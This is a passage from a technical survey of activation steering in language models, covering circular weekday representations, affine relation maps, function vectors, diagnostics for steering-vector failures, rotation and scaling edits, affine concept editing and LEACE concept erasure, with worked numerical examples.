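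Dai (2020), in *Word2vec Conjecture and A Limitative Result*, proves that adding a single vector v cannot take every day of the week to the next, however the seven distinct points representing the days are arranged. Seven steps lead from Monday back to Monday, so 7v = 0 and therefore v = 0, but adding zero leaves Monday where it was. Months and hours fail for the same reason, and so do opposites. If adding v takes "hot" to "cold" and "cold" to "hot", then 2v = 0. Dai points out that matrices can represent such relations. Addition also cannot represent steps whose order matters, because two vectors have the same sum in either order. On a globe, for example, going ten miles east and then ten miles north leads to a different place from going north first.

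An affine edit can map weekdays to one another even if their representations don't form a circle. If the differences between the seven points span six dimensions, some affine map sends each day to whichever day we choose. A circle allows a simpler map, a single rotation in one plane, which has far fewer parameters to estimate.

### Circular features in language models

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for such circles with sparse autoencoders. These networks rewrite each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. They grouped dictionary vectors that point in similar directions, then looked for groups whose activations form an irreducible shape, meaning one that does not split into statistically independent parts or into parts that are never active together. In GPT-2 they found days of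 the week, months of the year and years of the twentieth century, each in order around a circle. They picked out these three groups by eye, and an automatic score for irreducibility ranked them 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months.

They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is".

| Model | Weekday questions correct | Month questions correct |
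|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

GPT-2 has the circles but scores near chance, so a circle in the activations doesn't prove that the model can calculate with it.

In Mistral and Llama, Engels and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict the day's position on the circle from the activation at the day's name. They changed this position to that of a different day and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying in the whole activation from a prompt about the other day. When they tried points off the circle in Mistral, the answer depended mainly on the point's angle.

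So the position on the circle can control the answer. The edit replaced the old position with a known new one rather than rotating it, which makes it the "same level" edit in two dimensions. If the angle controls the answer, rotating every day by 103° should move every answer by two days. This is an inference, because the experiment did not apply one rotation to all seven days.

### Between the points

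Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tested what Llama 3.1 8B predicts when its activation is moved gradually from one day of the week to another. They fitted a smooth curve through the average layer 28 activations for the seven possible answers, then moved the activation in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line. Along the curve, probability passed through the days in order. Along the straight line, it jumped between non-adjacent days, and near the middle unrelated words sometimes became likelier than any day.

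Both paths end at the same point. If only the destination matters, adding the vector from Tuesday to Friday is enough when the starting day is Tuesday. The advantage of the curve is in its intermediate points, which for weekdays may not correspond to anything. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, steered around the weekday ring at layer 2 of the same model and found that the output changed in steps, hardly moving near each day and changing quickly in between. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday, which suggests that the ring encodes time continuously. But Gupta and colleagues found that clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3° around the ring, and phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far. Steering along the ring barely changed the model's predicted hour, while steering in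 a direction off the ring changed it by one or two hours.

They conclude that the ring is closer to seven separate states than to a continuous circle. A rotation by whole days could still work. The gaps between neighbouring days ranged from 44° to 60°, so a fixed two-day turn of 103° would miss its target by at most about 17°, while the boundary with the next day is at least 22° away. The output is also least sensitive near the days themselves. A rotation by half a day would probably produce nothing meaningful.

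Other concepts do have real intermediate values. Butt, Skierś and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, prompted image models for ordered attributes such as straight, slightly wavy, wavy, curly and coily hair. The activations for the middle attributes lay well off the straight line between the ends. When they added a fixed vector with a growing coefficient, the image kept its original attribute for a while and then jumped to the target. Their alternative learns a curve γ and a function e that reads an activation's position on it, then adds

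γ(e(h) + α) − γ(e(h)),

where α is how far to move. If γ is a straight line, the position cancels and this becomes a fixed shift. If γ bends, the added vector depends on the starting point, and in general no affine map reproduces it. On synthetic data with adjustable curvature, *Curveball Steering* (2026) found that fixed-vector steering fell behind a curved method as the curvature grew. A slightly bent path may therefore still be straight enough for a shift.

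### Relations between words

The last row of the table covers relations such as "the capital of", where each input has its own target. The map in that example has W with rows (0, 1) and (2, 0), and b = (3, 0). However, an affine map can send any three points in a plane that don't lie on a line to any three targets. With thousands of dimensions, it can fit thousands of pairs in the same way, so testing whether a relation is affine requires inputs that weren't used to fit the map.

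Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, ran this test on 47 relations, mainly in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. For each relation they looked for an affine map from the activation at the subject's name ("Italy"), in an early or middle layer, to the last-layer activation from which the model predicts the answer ("Rome"). They estimated the map's matrix, W, by averaging the Jacobian over eight examples rather than fitting it to pairs of activations. The Jacobian contains the rate at which each output coordinate changes with each input coordinate. This W underestimated how far the output moves, so they multiplied it by 2.25, a factor chosen once for the whole model.

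The main measure, faithfulness, is how often the map's top prediction for a new subject matches the model's. For 48% of the relations, the map recovered the right answer for most subjects.

| Relation | Faithfulness of the affine map |
|---|---|
| Adjective to superlative | 0.92–0.93 |
| Country to capital | 0.84–0.87 |
| Athlete to sport | 0.78–0.81 |
| Person to occupation | 0.41–0.46 |
| Company to chief executive | below 0.06 |

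The ranges cover different wordings of the prompt, except in the last row, where none of the linear methods Hernandez and colleagues tried scored above 0.06. GPT-J still named the chief executives of 69 companies correctly, so it must compute that relation with something more complicated than an affine map.

Two simpler maps were less faithful than the affine map in every category of relation. One was a pure shift, which adds the average difference between answer and subject activations, and the other decoded the subject activation unchanged. A linear regression on the same eight examples was also worse, but that comparison is uneven because the Jacobian draws on the model's weights, while the regression uses only the eight pairs. The small sample probably doesn't explain the shift's lower faithfulness, because eight examples should give a reasonable estimate of one average vector.

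To check that the model uses what the map describes, they ran the map backwards to calculate what vector to add to the representation of "Miles Davis" so that the model would predict "guitar" instead of "trumpet". These edits succeeded 81% of the time, averaged over relations. Each edit added a vector, but that vector was calculated for a particular subject and new answer.

*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) provides more recent evidence for the same conclusion. It trained affine probes on five language models and tested them on subjects left out of training. The probes recovered answers far above chance for people, companies, buildings, programming languages and films, with the best results for people and the worst for films. Because these are probe results, they are weaker evidence than the edits in GPT-J.

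### When the model can do the step itself

A serious objection to the table is that the edit may only have to select the task, and the same vector can do that for every input. The table is based on the assumption that the edit must move each activation all the way to its destination, but a language model already has layers that map a country to its capital or Monday to Wednesday.

Adding a single vector can make a model perform some tasks. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) gave models prompts with several examples of a task, such as pairs of opposites. They averaged the outputs of a few attention heads over these prompts and summed the averages into one "function vector". When they added this vector at the last token of a prompt without examples, about a third of the way through the model's layers, the model performed the task. Over six tasks,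 including opposites and capitals, accuracy rose from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in Llama 2 70B. These figures count only questions that the model could answer after seeing ten examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector brings out. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports the same effect in newer models, with function vectors reaching 96% on opposites and 100% on capitals in an instruction-tuned Gemma 2, and 88% and 48% in Mistral.

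Opposites are a strong test because Dai's proof shows that no added vector can take each word to its opposite and back. The function vector doesn't contradict the proof, because it changes what the later layers compute instead of mapping the words directly. Todd and colleagues found that the vectors lost most of their effect when added in late layers, as one would expect if they trigger a computation that needs layers to run in. The capital results fit this explanation too. In GPT-J, a shift is a poor replacement for the layers that find the capital, but it triggers them well. Whether a relation needs an affine edit therefore depends on whether the edit has to replace the layers that compute it. The section on full affine maps compares vectors with a matrix edit on such tasks.

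For cyclic concepts, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on the objection. It studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" and found that the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February, rather than rotating the circle of months. The circle is present at the word "August" in every layer. At the last token, where the model combines the month with the number, the circle appears reliably only in layers 22 to 25, although the result has begun to emerge by layer 18.

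Copying the relevant part of the activation between prompts confirmed this. When it was copied from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When it was copied from a month question into a sum, the model gave the expected number, sometimes with 100 added, in more than 60% of cases, and never a month. A group of 28 neurons in layer 18 does most of this addition, whether the question is about months, weekdays, hours or plain numbers.

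This supports half of the objection. The model computes the cyclic step itself, so an edit that selects "two days later" could leave the rest to the model. Feucht and colleagues did not test whether a fixed vector can make that selection. The model also makes errors in the step itself, answering 82% of month questions correctly for offsets of up to a year. Most of the errors were on questions that count past December.

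Adding one to every answer at that layer still requires a rotation, though not in the plane of the weekdays. The model represents the sum on several circles at once, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, and adding one to every sum means turning these circles by 180°, 72° and 36° respectively. Feucht and colleagues steered the answers by setting the angles on these circles to match a chosen sum, but they had to enlarge the circles' radius tenfold to do it.

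These results cover one model and questions that count forwards, and other networks may work differently. The small networks in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) were trained only to add numbers modulo 59. They place the numbers on a circle, and some of them compute the sum by combining angles on it.

The limit from the sorting experiments with prefixes also applies here. GPT-2 can't answer the weekday questions even when asked directly, so it has no ability for a vector to select. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, argue for a further limit. In their analysis of simplified transformers, an added task vector acts like a single worked example, from which the model can learn only a rank-one map. All outputs of such a map lie on one line, so it can swap two vectors x and y only if y = x or y = −x. They predicted that task vectors would fail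 on two-way tasks of this kind, and found such failures in real language models.

The theory is incomplete. Taken literally, it implies that a rank-one map could not send ten countries to ten different capitals either, yet added vectors do this in several models. Real models evidently supply knowledge that the simplified ones lack. *Rules Amortize, Pairings Don't* (2026) also reports a rank limit for fixed task vectors on two-way language tasks. It finds that a fixed vector can replace examples that follow a rule, but arbitrary pairings have to stay in the prompt.

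## Testing whether a shift is enough

When adding a steering vector fails to change a behaviour, the edit may be of the wrong kind. It may also fail for simpler reasons, such as a poorly estimated vector or the wrong layer or coefficient. Four steps help to tell these causes apart: comparing the differences between paired activations, comparing the two groups' covariances, fitting several kinds of edit and testing them on new pairs, and sweeping the steering coefficient while measuring what else changes.

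### How often shifts fail

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, were the first to study how the effect of steering varies from input to input. In Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat, they computed difference-of-means vectors for 40 multiple-choice datasets, most of which covered a single behaviour. They added each vector with seven coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured how steeply the model's preference for the target answer rose with the coefficient. On several datasets, the preference fell for almost half of the questions.

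The answer format was part of the cause. The target answer was "A" as often as "B" in the training data, yet many vectors worked better for one letter, and the favoured letter varied between datasets. A poor choice of layer is a less likely cause, because Tan and colleagues tried every layer on separate validation questions and found that the best one was much the same across datasets. Datasets that steered badly in one model also tended to steer badly in the other (rank correlation 0.77), so the failures seem to depend more on the behaviour, or on how the questions present it, than on the model.

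Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues tested whether better training prompts would make steering more reliable in Llama 2 7B Chat (*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, 2025). For each of 36 datasets, they computed vectors from seven types of prompt, which differed in whether they included an instruction, worked examples or the answer itself. They used 250 training questions and 500 test questions. Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of the test questions, ranging from 3% to 50% by dataset. The seven types of prompt produced vectors with different directions (cosines from 0.07 to 0.86), but none was clearly best, and a dataset that steered badly with one type usually steered badly with the others. So the choice of training prompts does not explain most of the failures.

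### Step 1: compare the paired differences

The test uses pairs of activations from the same layer and for the same input, one without the behaviour and one with it. A pair can come from two answers to one question, or from one question with and without an instruction. Subtracting the first activation from the second gives a difference δ, and the steering vector v is the mean of these differences. The test measures the cosine between δ and v, and the length of δ, for each pair. If the cosines are close to 1 and the lengths are similar, the same vector suits every pair.

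Braun and colleagues found that datasets with a higher average cosine had larger steering effects and fewer questions that moved the wrong way. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis on the same experiments, Braun (2025) also measured the lengths of the differences. The relative spread of lengths was similar for all datasets, so it does not explain why some steer badly. But the differences were on average about twice as long as v for the datasets that steered best, and more than four times as long for those that steered worst.

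This ratio also measures how closely the differences agree in direction. The length of v equals the average of |δ| × cos(δ, v), so a ratio of 2 corresponds to a length-weighted average cosine of 0.5, and a ratio of 4 to 0.25. Even for behaviours that steer well, the differences are therefore far from perfectly aligned.

The ratio also roughly indicates how many pairs the estimate needs. If the differences are four times as long as v, their average squared distance from v is about 15|v|². Averaging 150 pairs reduces the expected squared error to about 0.1|v|², so the estimate should have a cosine of about 0.95 with the true mean. This agrees with Braun's finding that, for most datasets, vectors from 150 pairs had cosines above 0.95 with vectors from 500 pairs. Computing one vector from each half of the pairs is a simple check. If the two vectors point in different directions, more pairs are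 needed before a failure can be attributed to the kind of edit.

Differences between pairs can point in different directions even when a rotation would not help. Suppose two pairs both start at (2, 1), but one ends at (6, 4) and the other at (6, −2). The differences, (4, 3) and (4, −3), are 74° apart. Any edit that depends only on the activation must send both to the same place, and the best choice is the midpoint, (6, 1), which a shift of (4, 0) reaches. This kind of disagreement can come from irrelevant differences between the texts, from answer letters, or from a dataset that mixes several behaviours. But a rotation or scaling makes the difference depend on the starting activation in a predictable way, which step 3 tests.

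More agreement does not necessarily improve steering either. When Braun added instructions to the training prompts, the differences agreed so closely that, for most datasets, vectors from ten pairs had cosines above 0.95 with the final vector, but these vectors steered no better. One likely reason is that the same instruction adds much the same thing to every pair, whether or not it matters for the behaviour. The test questions also had no instructions, which may have put these vectors at a disadvantage.

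Braun concludes that a fixed shift is too simple for the behaviours that steer badly, but calls the evidence correlational. The experiments did not test a more complex edit, so they don't show whether one would have worked.

### Step 2: compare the covariances

A shift doesn't change a group's covariance, so any difference between the two groups' covariances remains afterwards. If the target group varies more along v, scaling along v may help. If its variance is larger by the same factor in every direction, uniform scaling may help. If it has similar variances but along different directions, a rotation is the obvious edit to try.

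The full covariance matrix is too large to compare reliably using a few hundred activations. In Llama 2 7B, where d = 4,096, it has about 8.4 million distinct entries. Comparing the variance along v and along the few directions in which the activations vary most is more practical. Splitting one group in half and comparing the halves shows how large a difference chance alone produces.

Equal covariances don't rule out a rotation, as the earlier 90° example showed, and a difference in covariances may be unrelated to the behaviour. In the examples Braun plots, the two groups have similarly shaped distributions along v even when steering works poorly, so rescaling along v alone would probably not fix the problem.

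Braun also measured how much the two groups overlap along v. They were clearly separate only for behaviours that steered well. Linear classifiers separated the groups almost completely whether or not the behaviour steered well, but Braun fitted the classifiers to 1,000 activations in 4,096 dimensions and measured the separation on those same activations. With so many dimensions, a linear classifier can almost always separate any two groups, even ones with random labels, so only separation on held-out activations would be evidence of a better direction than v.

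### Step 3: fit several edits and test them on new pairs

Set some pairs aside, and use the rest to fit edits of the form

h → W(h − μ₁) + μ₂,

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the mean starting and target activations. All of these edits match the means, so they differ only in W. In the table, x is a starting activation minus μ₁, and y is its target minus μ₂.

| Edit | W | How to fit it |
|---|---|---|
| Shift | I | Only the means are needed |
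| Uniform scaling | kI | k = Σ x·y / Σ\|x\|² |
| Rotation | R | Orthogonal Procrustes |
| Low-rank affine map | I plus a matrix of rank r | Reduced-rank regression of y − x on x |
| Full affine map | Any matrix | Least-squares regression of y on x |

The orthogonal Procrustes problem, which Schönemann solved in 1966, is to find the rotation R that brings each x as close as possible to its y, by minimising Σ|Rx − y|². Expanding the square gives Σ|x|² + Σ|y|² − 2Σ y·Rx. Rotation doesn't change the first two terms, so the task is to maximise Σ y·Rx:

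1. Add up the matrices yxᵀ over all pairs to get M.
2. Compute the singular value decomposition M = USVᵀ. Here U and V preserve lengths, and S is diagonal and only scales.
3. Leave out the scaling and take R = UVᵀ.

This works because Σ y·Rx equals the trace of S(UᵀRV). UᵀRV preserves lengths, so its diagonal entries can't exceed 1. The trace is largest when they all equal 1, which happens when R = UVᵀ. If this R has determinant −1, it includes a reflection, and reversing the sign of the column of U for the smallest singular value gives the best pure rotation.

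Subtracting the means first is important because otherwise the rotation also has to account for the shift. *Fair Fact-Checking* (Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues, 2026) and *Rotate2Think* (2026) both centre the two groups, fit the rotation, and then add the target mean back.

The following example has three fitting pairs and two held-out pairs. The held-out pairs follow an exact 90° rotation about the mean, while two of the fitting pairs differ from that rotation by 1 in their second coordinate.

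| Use | Before | After | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting | (6, 2) | (1, 7) | (−5, 5) |
| Fitting | (3, 3) | (0, 5) | (−3, 2) |
| Fitting | (3, 1) | (2, 3) | (−1, 2) |
| Held out | (4, 4) | (−1, 5) | (−5, 1) |
| Held out | (5, 1) | (2, 6) | (−3, 5) |

The means of the fitting pairs are (4, 2) and (1, 5), so v = (−3, 3). The three differences pass the directional test, since their cosines with v are 1.00, 0.98 and 0.95, but their lengths range from 2.2 to 7.1. The variance also falls from 2 to 0.67 in the first coordinate and rises from 0.67 to 2.67 in the second, as it might after a rotation.

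For these pairs, M has rows (0, −2) and (6, 2). In two dimensions, the best rotation angle satisfies tan θ = (M₂₁ − M₁₂) / (M₁₁ + M₂₂) = 8/2, so θ is about 76°. The table shows the average squared error of each edit.

| Edit | Fitting pairs | Held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Shift | 4.67 | 6.00 |
| Uniform scaling, k = 0.25 | 3.17 | 3.19 |
| Rotation by 76° | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Affine map with r = 1 | 0.31 | 6.18 |
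| Full affine map | 0 | 2.50 |

The full affine map fits the three pairs perfectly, including their errors, and does much worse than the rotation on new pairs. The rank-1 map does even worse, because a rotation changes two directions and so needs r = 2. Uniform scaling beats the shift because it moves every point towards the target mean, which reduces the average error without putting any point in the right place. The fitted scaling shrinks the set to a quarter of its size, even though the targets are spread slightly more widely than the starting points.

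Ahmad and colleagues ran a similar comparison in eight real models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The models judged whether claims were true, and were less accurate in other languages than in English. For each of seven languages, the researchers used 750 translated claims to fit edits that map activations onto their English counterparts, then tested the edits on 750 other claims. They measured AUROC, the probability that a model scores a random true claim above a random false one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

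| Edit | Average AUROC outside English |
|---|---|
| None | 0.820 |
| Shift and rotation | 0.853 |
| Unconstrained linear map | 0.786 |
| Rotation fitted to mismatched claims | 0.621 |
| Random rotation of similar size | 0.658 |

The shift alone gave 43% of the full improvement and the rotation alone gave 74%, so the shift helped but was not enough. The unconstrained map was worse than no edit, probably because 750 pairs are too few to estimate it. The mismatched claims are a useful control because they keep both sets of activations and break only the pairing. In an earlier version of the study, a single steering vector failed this control in four of six models.

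When there are fewer pairs than dimensions, the pairs determine the rotation only in the directions they span. Ahmad and colleagues found that the remaining directions made up at most 1.7% of a held-out activation. When they instead chose the solution closest to the identity, AUROC changed by less than 0.001.

A lower error on held-out pairs does not guarantee a better result. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) fitted maps between separate models, each trained on a different language. An affine map had a lower mean squared error than a Procrustes rotation (0.439 versus 0.689), but the rotation matched sentences to their translations better. A rotation preserves the angles between activations, while an affine map can distort them to reduce the error. The final choice between edits should therefore depend on how the model behaves after each one.

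### Step 4: sweep the coefficient

The last step is to try a range of coefficients and plot the change in behaviour against the change in general ability. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) did this with shifts for seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination, in four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Raj chose the layer by its effect on behaviour, then tried nine coefficients from −2 to 2. For each behaviour and each direction (more of it or less), Raj selected the coefficient with the largest effect that kept the drop on each of three ability benchmarks within a set limit, allowing for sampling error. Raj then tested these choices on new questions without further tuning.

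| Allowed loss | Cases with a usable coefficient | Of these, passed both tests on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 24 of 56 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 percentage points | 55 of 56 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 percentage points | 56 of 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

The average effect on behaviour was almost the same on the new questions (0.124) as on the validation questions (0.125). At the tightest budget, most failures were on the ability tests, although Raj notes that sampling error may explain some of them. Random vectors of the same length and vectors computed from shuffled labels had almost no effect, so the learned directions caused the change.

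Shifts that passed these tests could still do harm, and some worked less well in free text. With the 3-point budget, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6% on average, and accuracy on school mathematics fell by 10 points, though on a test of only 64 questions. In open-ended answers, another model rated sycophancy at 1.35 out of 4 with negative steering, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 with positive steering. Hallucination, however, rose from 1.86 without steering to about 2.08 with either negative or positive steering.

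Raj tested only shifts, so these results don't show whether another edit would do better. Finding out would require making the same plot for each candidate edit.

Looking at individual inputs also helps. If each input has a coefficient that works but the coefficients differ, the direction is probably right and the amount should depend on the activation. If some inputs move the wrong way at every positive coefficient, a different amount of the same vector won't fix them.

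### Reading the results

The table combines the four steps. Its entries are inferences from the mathematics and the studies above, and nobody has tested them together as a procedure.

| Sign | Likely explanation | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Two halves of the data give different vectors | Poor estimate | More pairs |
| The vector works well at another layer | Poor layer | A layer sweep on validation inputs |
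| Success depends on the answer letter | The vector encodes the format | Pairs in several formats |
| Ability falls before the behaviour changes enough | Coefficient too large for this vector and layer | Another layer, then another kind of edit |
| Differences point the same way, but their length depends on the starting component along v | The amount should vary | Scaling along v, or setting a fixed level |
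| Differences disagree, and a rotation beats a shift on held-out pairs | The direction should vary | Rotation |
| Differences disagree, and no edit beats a shift on held-out pairs | Irrelevant variation or mixed behaviours | Cleaner pairs, or separate vectors for each behaviour |
| A richer edit reduces the error but doesn't improve the behaviour | The extra geometry doesn't matter here | Keep the shift |

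### Comparing kinds of edit fairly

A coefficient of 5 and a rotation of 20° have no common scale, so one edit can look better only because it is stronger. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* avoids this by using the same direction for every edit and adjusting each edit's strength until the mean concept score reaches the same target, such as 0.5. It then compares the edits by their effect on the task and by the edited model's perplexity on 200 held-out Wikipedia passages and accuracy on 300 questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

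Edits with the same mean concept score can affect individual activations differently. Adding a fixed vector turns short activations further than long ones, so a shift that reaches the right average will turn some too far and others too little. The spread of concept scores is therefore worth reporting along with the mean.

This calibration makes sense only when the goal is to express more or less of one concept. For a task such as moving each weekday forward by two, a better test compares how often the methods produce correct answers when they reduce the model's ability by the same amount.

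For a fair comparison, each method also needs a similar amount of tuning. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of steering Gemma 2 2B and 9B and found that sparse autoencoders were not competitive. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) later brought sparse autoencoders close to LoRA's score on the same benchmark by choosing and labelling their features differently. The earlier poor result was therefore partly due to how the features were chosen.

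Prompting should be one of the baselines. It beat every other steering method in AxBench, with fine-tuning second, so a rotation that beats a shift may still be worse than a prompt. If a prompt produces the behaviour when a shift does not, the model has the ability, and activations recorded with and without the prompt can serve as the pairs for step 3. If neither works, the model may lack the ability, and fine-tuning may be a better option than a more complex edit.

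Prompting and steering can produce similar behaviour through different activations. Mishra and colleagues proved that no prompt exactly reproduces a shifted activation. They also proved that if a vector is chosen to force a match at one token, the activations almost surely differ at the next. In three small models, their search algorithm recovered the original prompts from unedited activations but found no match for steered activations, even at the first token. The closest real tokens usually spelled out the original prompt, which did not produce the steered behaviour.

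Success with an activation edit is not evidence that some prompt would have the same effect, so the two need separate tests. The proof does not show that steered activations are harmful, and it does not cover quantised models, which store numbers at low precision and so might produce exact matches. Mishra and colleagues found no exact matches in a test on a 4-bit model.

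## Scaling along one direction: strengthening, removing or fixing a concept

The smallest step beyond a shift is the edit from the first section that multiplies an activation's component along one direction by a factor k:

h → h + (k − 1)(u·h)u,

where u is a vector of length 1 along the concept. This is a linear map with W = I + (k − 1)uuᵀ, which differs from the identity only along u.

### What the factor does

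The dot product of the edited activation with u is u·h + (k − 1)(u·h) = k(u·h), because u·u = 1. The table shows the edit applied to h = (2, 1) with u = (0.6, 0.8), so the component along u starts at 2.

| k | Effect on the component | (2, 1) goes to | New component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Doubles it | (3.2, 2.6) | 4 |
| 0.5 | Halves it | (1.4, 0.2) | 1 |
| 0 | Removes it | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 |
| −1 | Reflects it | (−0.4, −2.2) | −2 |

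The edit also multiplies differences between activations along u by k, so the activations' variance in that direction changes by a factor of k². Scaling by 1/k undoes the edit unless k = 0, which destroys the information along u.

Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, built this edit into the weights of five instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. If a layer writes Mz to the residual stream, where M is its output matrix, replacing M with (I + (k − 1)uuᵀ)M multiplies the component of that output along u by k, without adding computation when the model runs. They found a direction for brevity by contrasting prompts that elicit long answers with prompts that ask for short ones. They chose a separate factor for each layer to shorten answers while disturbing the model's predictions as little as possible. The average answer fell from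 107.8 to 60.7 tokens. In preliminary tests, doubling the component at every layer produced degenerate text.

The test prompts already asked for a very brief answer, so there was probably a brevity component to amplify. Glass and colleagues point out that amplification can't introduce a feature that is absent. Their result therefore doesn't show that the edit would shorten answers to ordinary prompts.

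Scaling the residual stream at several layers is riskier than scaling what each layer adds to it, because the factors compound. A component present from the start grows about 17-fold if we multiply it by 1.1 at each of 30 layers.

Reflection can test whether a model relies on a concept. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) applied it to BERT, an early language model, to see whether information about relative clauses affects how it matches verbs to subjects. A step size of 1 gave an exact mirror image. Step sizes of 6 and especially 8 also caused errors in control sentences, where the edit should have had little effect, possibly because the activations had left their normal range. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (2026) uses the same reflection in vision models to reverse a feature of an image. However, reflecting a component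 through zero swaps "present" and "absent" only if zero lies halfway between them.

### Choosing the zero point

*Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* argues that the origin rarely represents the absence of a concept well. Typical activations can lie far from the origin, and the usual level of a behaviour may not be zero. The paper's alternative, affine concept editing, measures the concept relative to a reference activation h₀.

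Let r be a vector along the concept, and let proj(h) = (r·h / |r|²)r be the part of h along r. We can split the displacement from the reference into a part along r and a part perpendicular to it:

h = h₀ + [(h − h₀) − proj(h − h₀)] + αr, where α = r·(h − h₀) / |r|².

Here α measures the level of the concept relative to h₀. To set that level, we replace the old α with a chosen value and simplify:

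h → h − proj(h) + proj(h₀) + αr.

The first subtraction removes the old component, the next term restores the reference level, and the last adds the desired amount. If h₀ is μ₋, the mean activation without the behaviour, and r is the difference of means, μ₊ − μ₋, then α = 0 sets every activation to the average level without the behaviour, and α = 1 sets it to the average level with the behaviour.

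Suppose μ₋ = (10, 2) and μ₊ = (16, 2), so r = (6, 0). The table compares five edits on three activations. The first two activations lack the behaviour, and the third shows it.

| Edit | (9, 1) | (11, 3) | (16, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift by r | (15, 1) | (17, 3) | (22, 2) |
| Plain removal | (0, 1) | (0, 3) | (0, 2) |
| Plain removal, then add r | (6, 1) | (6, 3) | (6, 2) |
| Affine concept editing, α = 0 | (10, 1) | (10, 3) | (10, 2) |
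| Affine concept editing, α = 1 | (16, 1) | (16, 3) | (16, 2) |

The shift brings the first two activations close to the right level but pushes the third well past it. Plain removal sets all three levels to 0, far below anything in the data. Adding r then raises them only to 6, which is still below the average level without the behaviour.

Plain removal can also distort the rest of the activation, because the next layer normalises its input. With all gains at 1, RMSNorm turns the second coordinate of (11, 3) into 0.37. The normalised value is 1.41 after plain removal, nearly four times as large, but only 0.41 after the edit with α = 0. This may help explain why removing a direction sometimes makes a model produce nonsense. In the paper's tests on refusal in ten models, affine concept editing generally gave more consistent control than addition or plain removal.

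Setting every input to the same level also erases real differences between inputs. To keep them, we can scale the distance from the reference instead, as in the earlier example that took 10, 10 and 16 to 10, 10 and 22:

h → h + (k − 1)(u·(h − h₀))u.

To swap the two average levels, 10 and 16, we would set k = −1 and place the reference halfway between them, at 13.

Editing several concepts is harder if their directions overlap. For example, let u₁ = (1, 0) and u₂ = (0.6, 0.8), and take the activation 2u₁ + 5u₂ = (5, 4). Projecting out u₁ gives (0, 4), which also cuts the component along u₂ from 6.2 to 3.2. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) instead solves for the amounts 2 and 5, changes the chosen one, and rebuilds the activation. Setting the first amount to zero gives (3, 4), which is exactly 5u₂. However, a later layer that reads the component along u₁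 would still get 3. The direction we use to write a concept can therefore differ from the one we should use to measure it.

### LEACE: the smallest edit that erases a concept

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph et al., 2023) uses this freedom to erase a concept while changing the activations as little as possible. It builds on a theorem that no linear classifier can predict a concept better than a constant guess if and only if all the groups have the same mean activation.

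If both groups have the same mean m, no linear classifier can beat a constant guess under a convex loss, such as the one used in logistic regression. For a classifier that outputs w·h + t, the average loss on each group is at least the loss at the group's average output, w·m + t. This output is the same for both groups, so always giving it does at least as well. Conversely, if the means differ, logistic regression can improve on a constant guess by giving some weight to the difference between them.

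"Better" here means a lower loss rather than higher accuracy. If one group has values 1, 1 and −2 and the other has −1, −1 and 2, both means are 0, yet a threshold at 0 classifies four of the six points correctly. A logistic regression fitted to these values still assigns every point a probability of one half.

Any affine map that sends the difference of means, δ = μ₁ − μ₂, to zero satisfies the theorem's condition. Projecting out δ does this, but it is generally not the smallest such edit. For two groups, the LEACE formula simplifies to

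h → h − [w·(h − μ) / (w·δ)] δ, with w = Σ⁻¹δ,

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of all the activations together. (If Σ has no inverse, a pseudoinverse takes its place.) The edit moves activations along δ, but it measures how far to move them along w. Mathematicians call such a map an oblique projection, because it doesn't move points at right angles to the surface on which they land.

Belrose and colleagues give an example with four points split between groups A and B. The first coordinate carries no information about the group. The second coordinate equals the first plus 1 in group A and the first minus 1 in group B.

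| Point | Group | Projecting out δ | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | A | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (1, 0) | B | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (−1, 0) | A | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| (−1, −2) | B | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |

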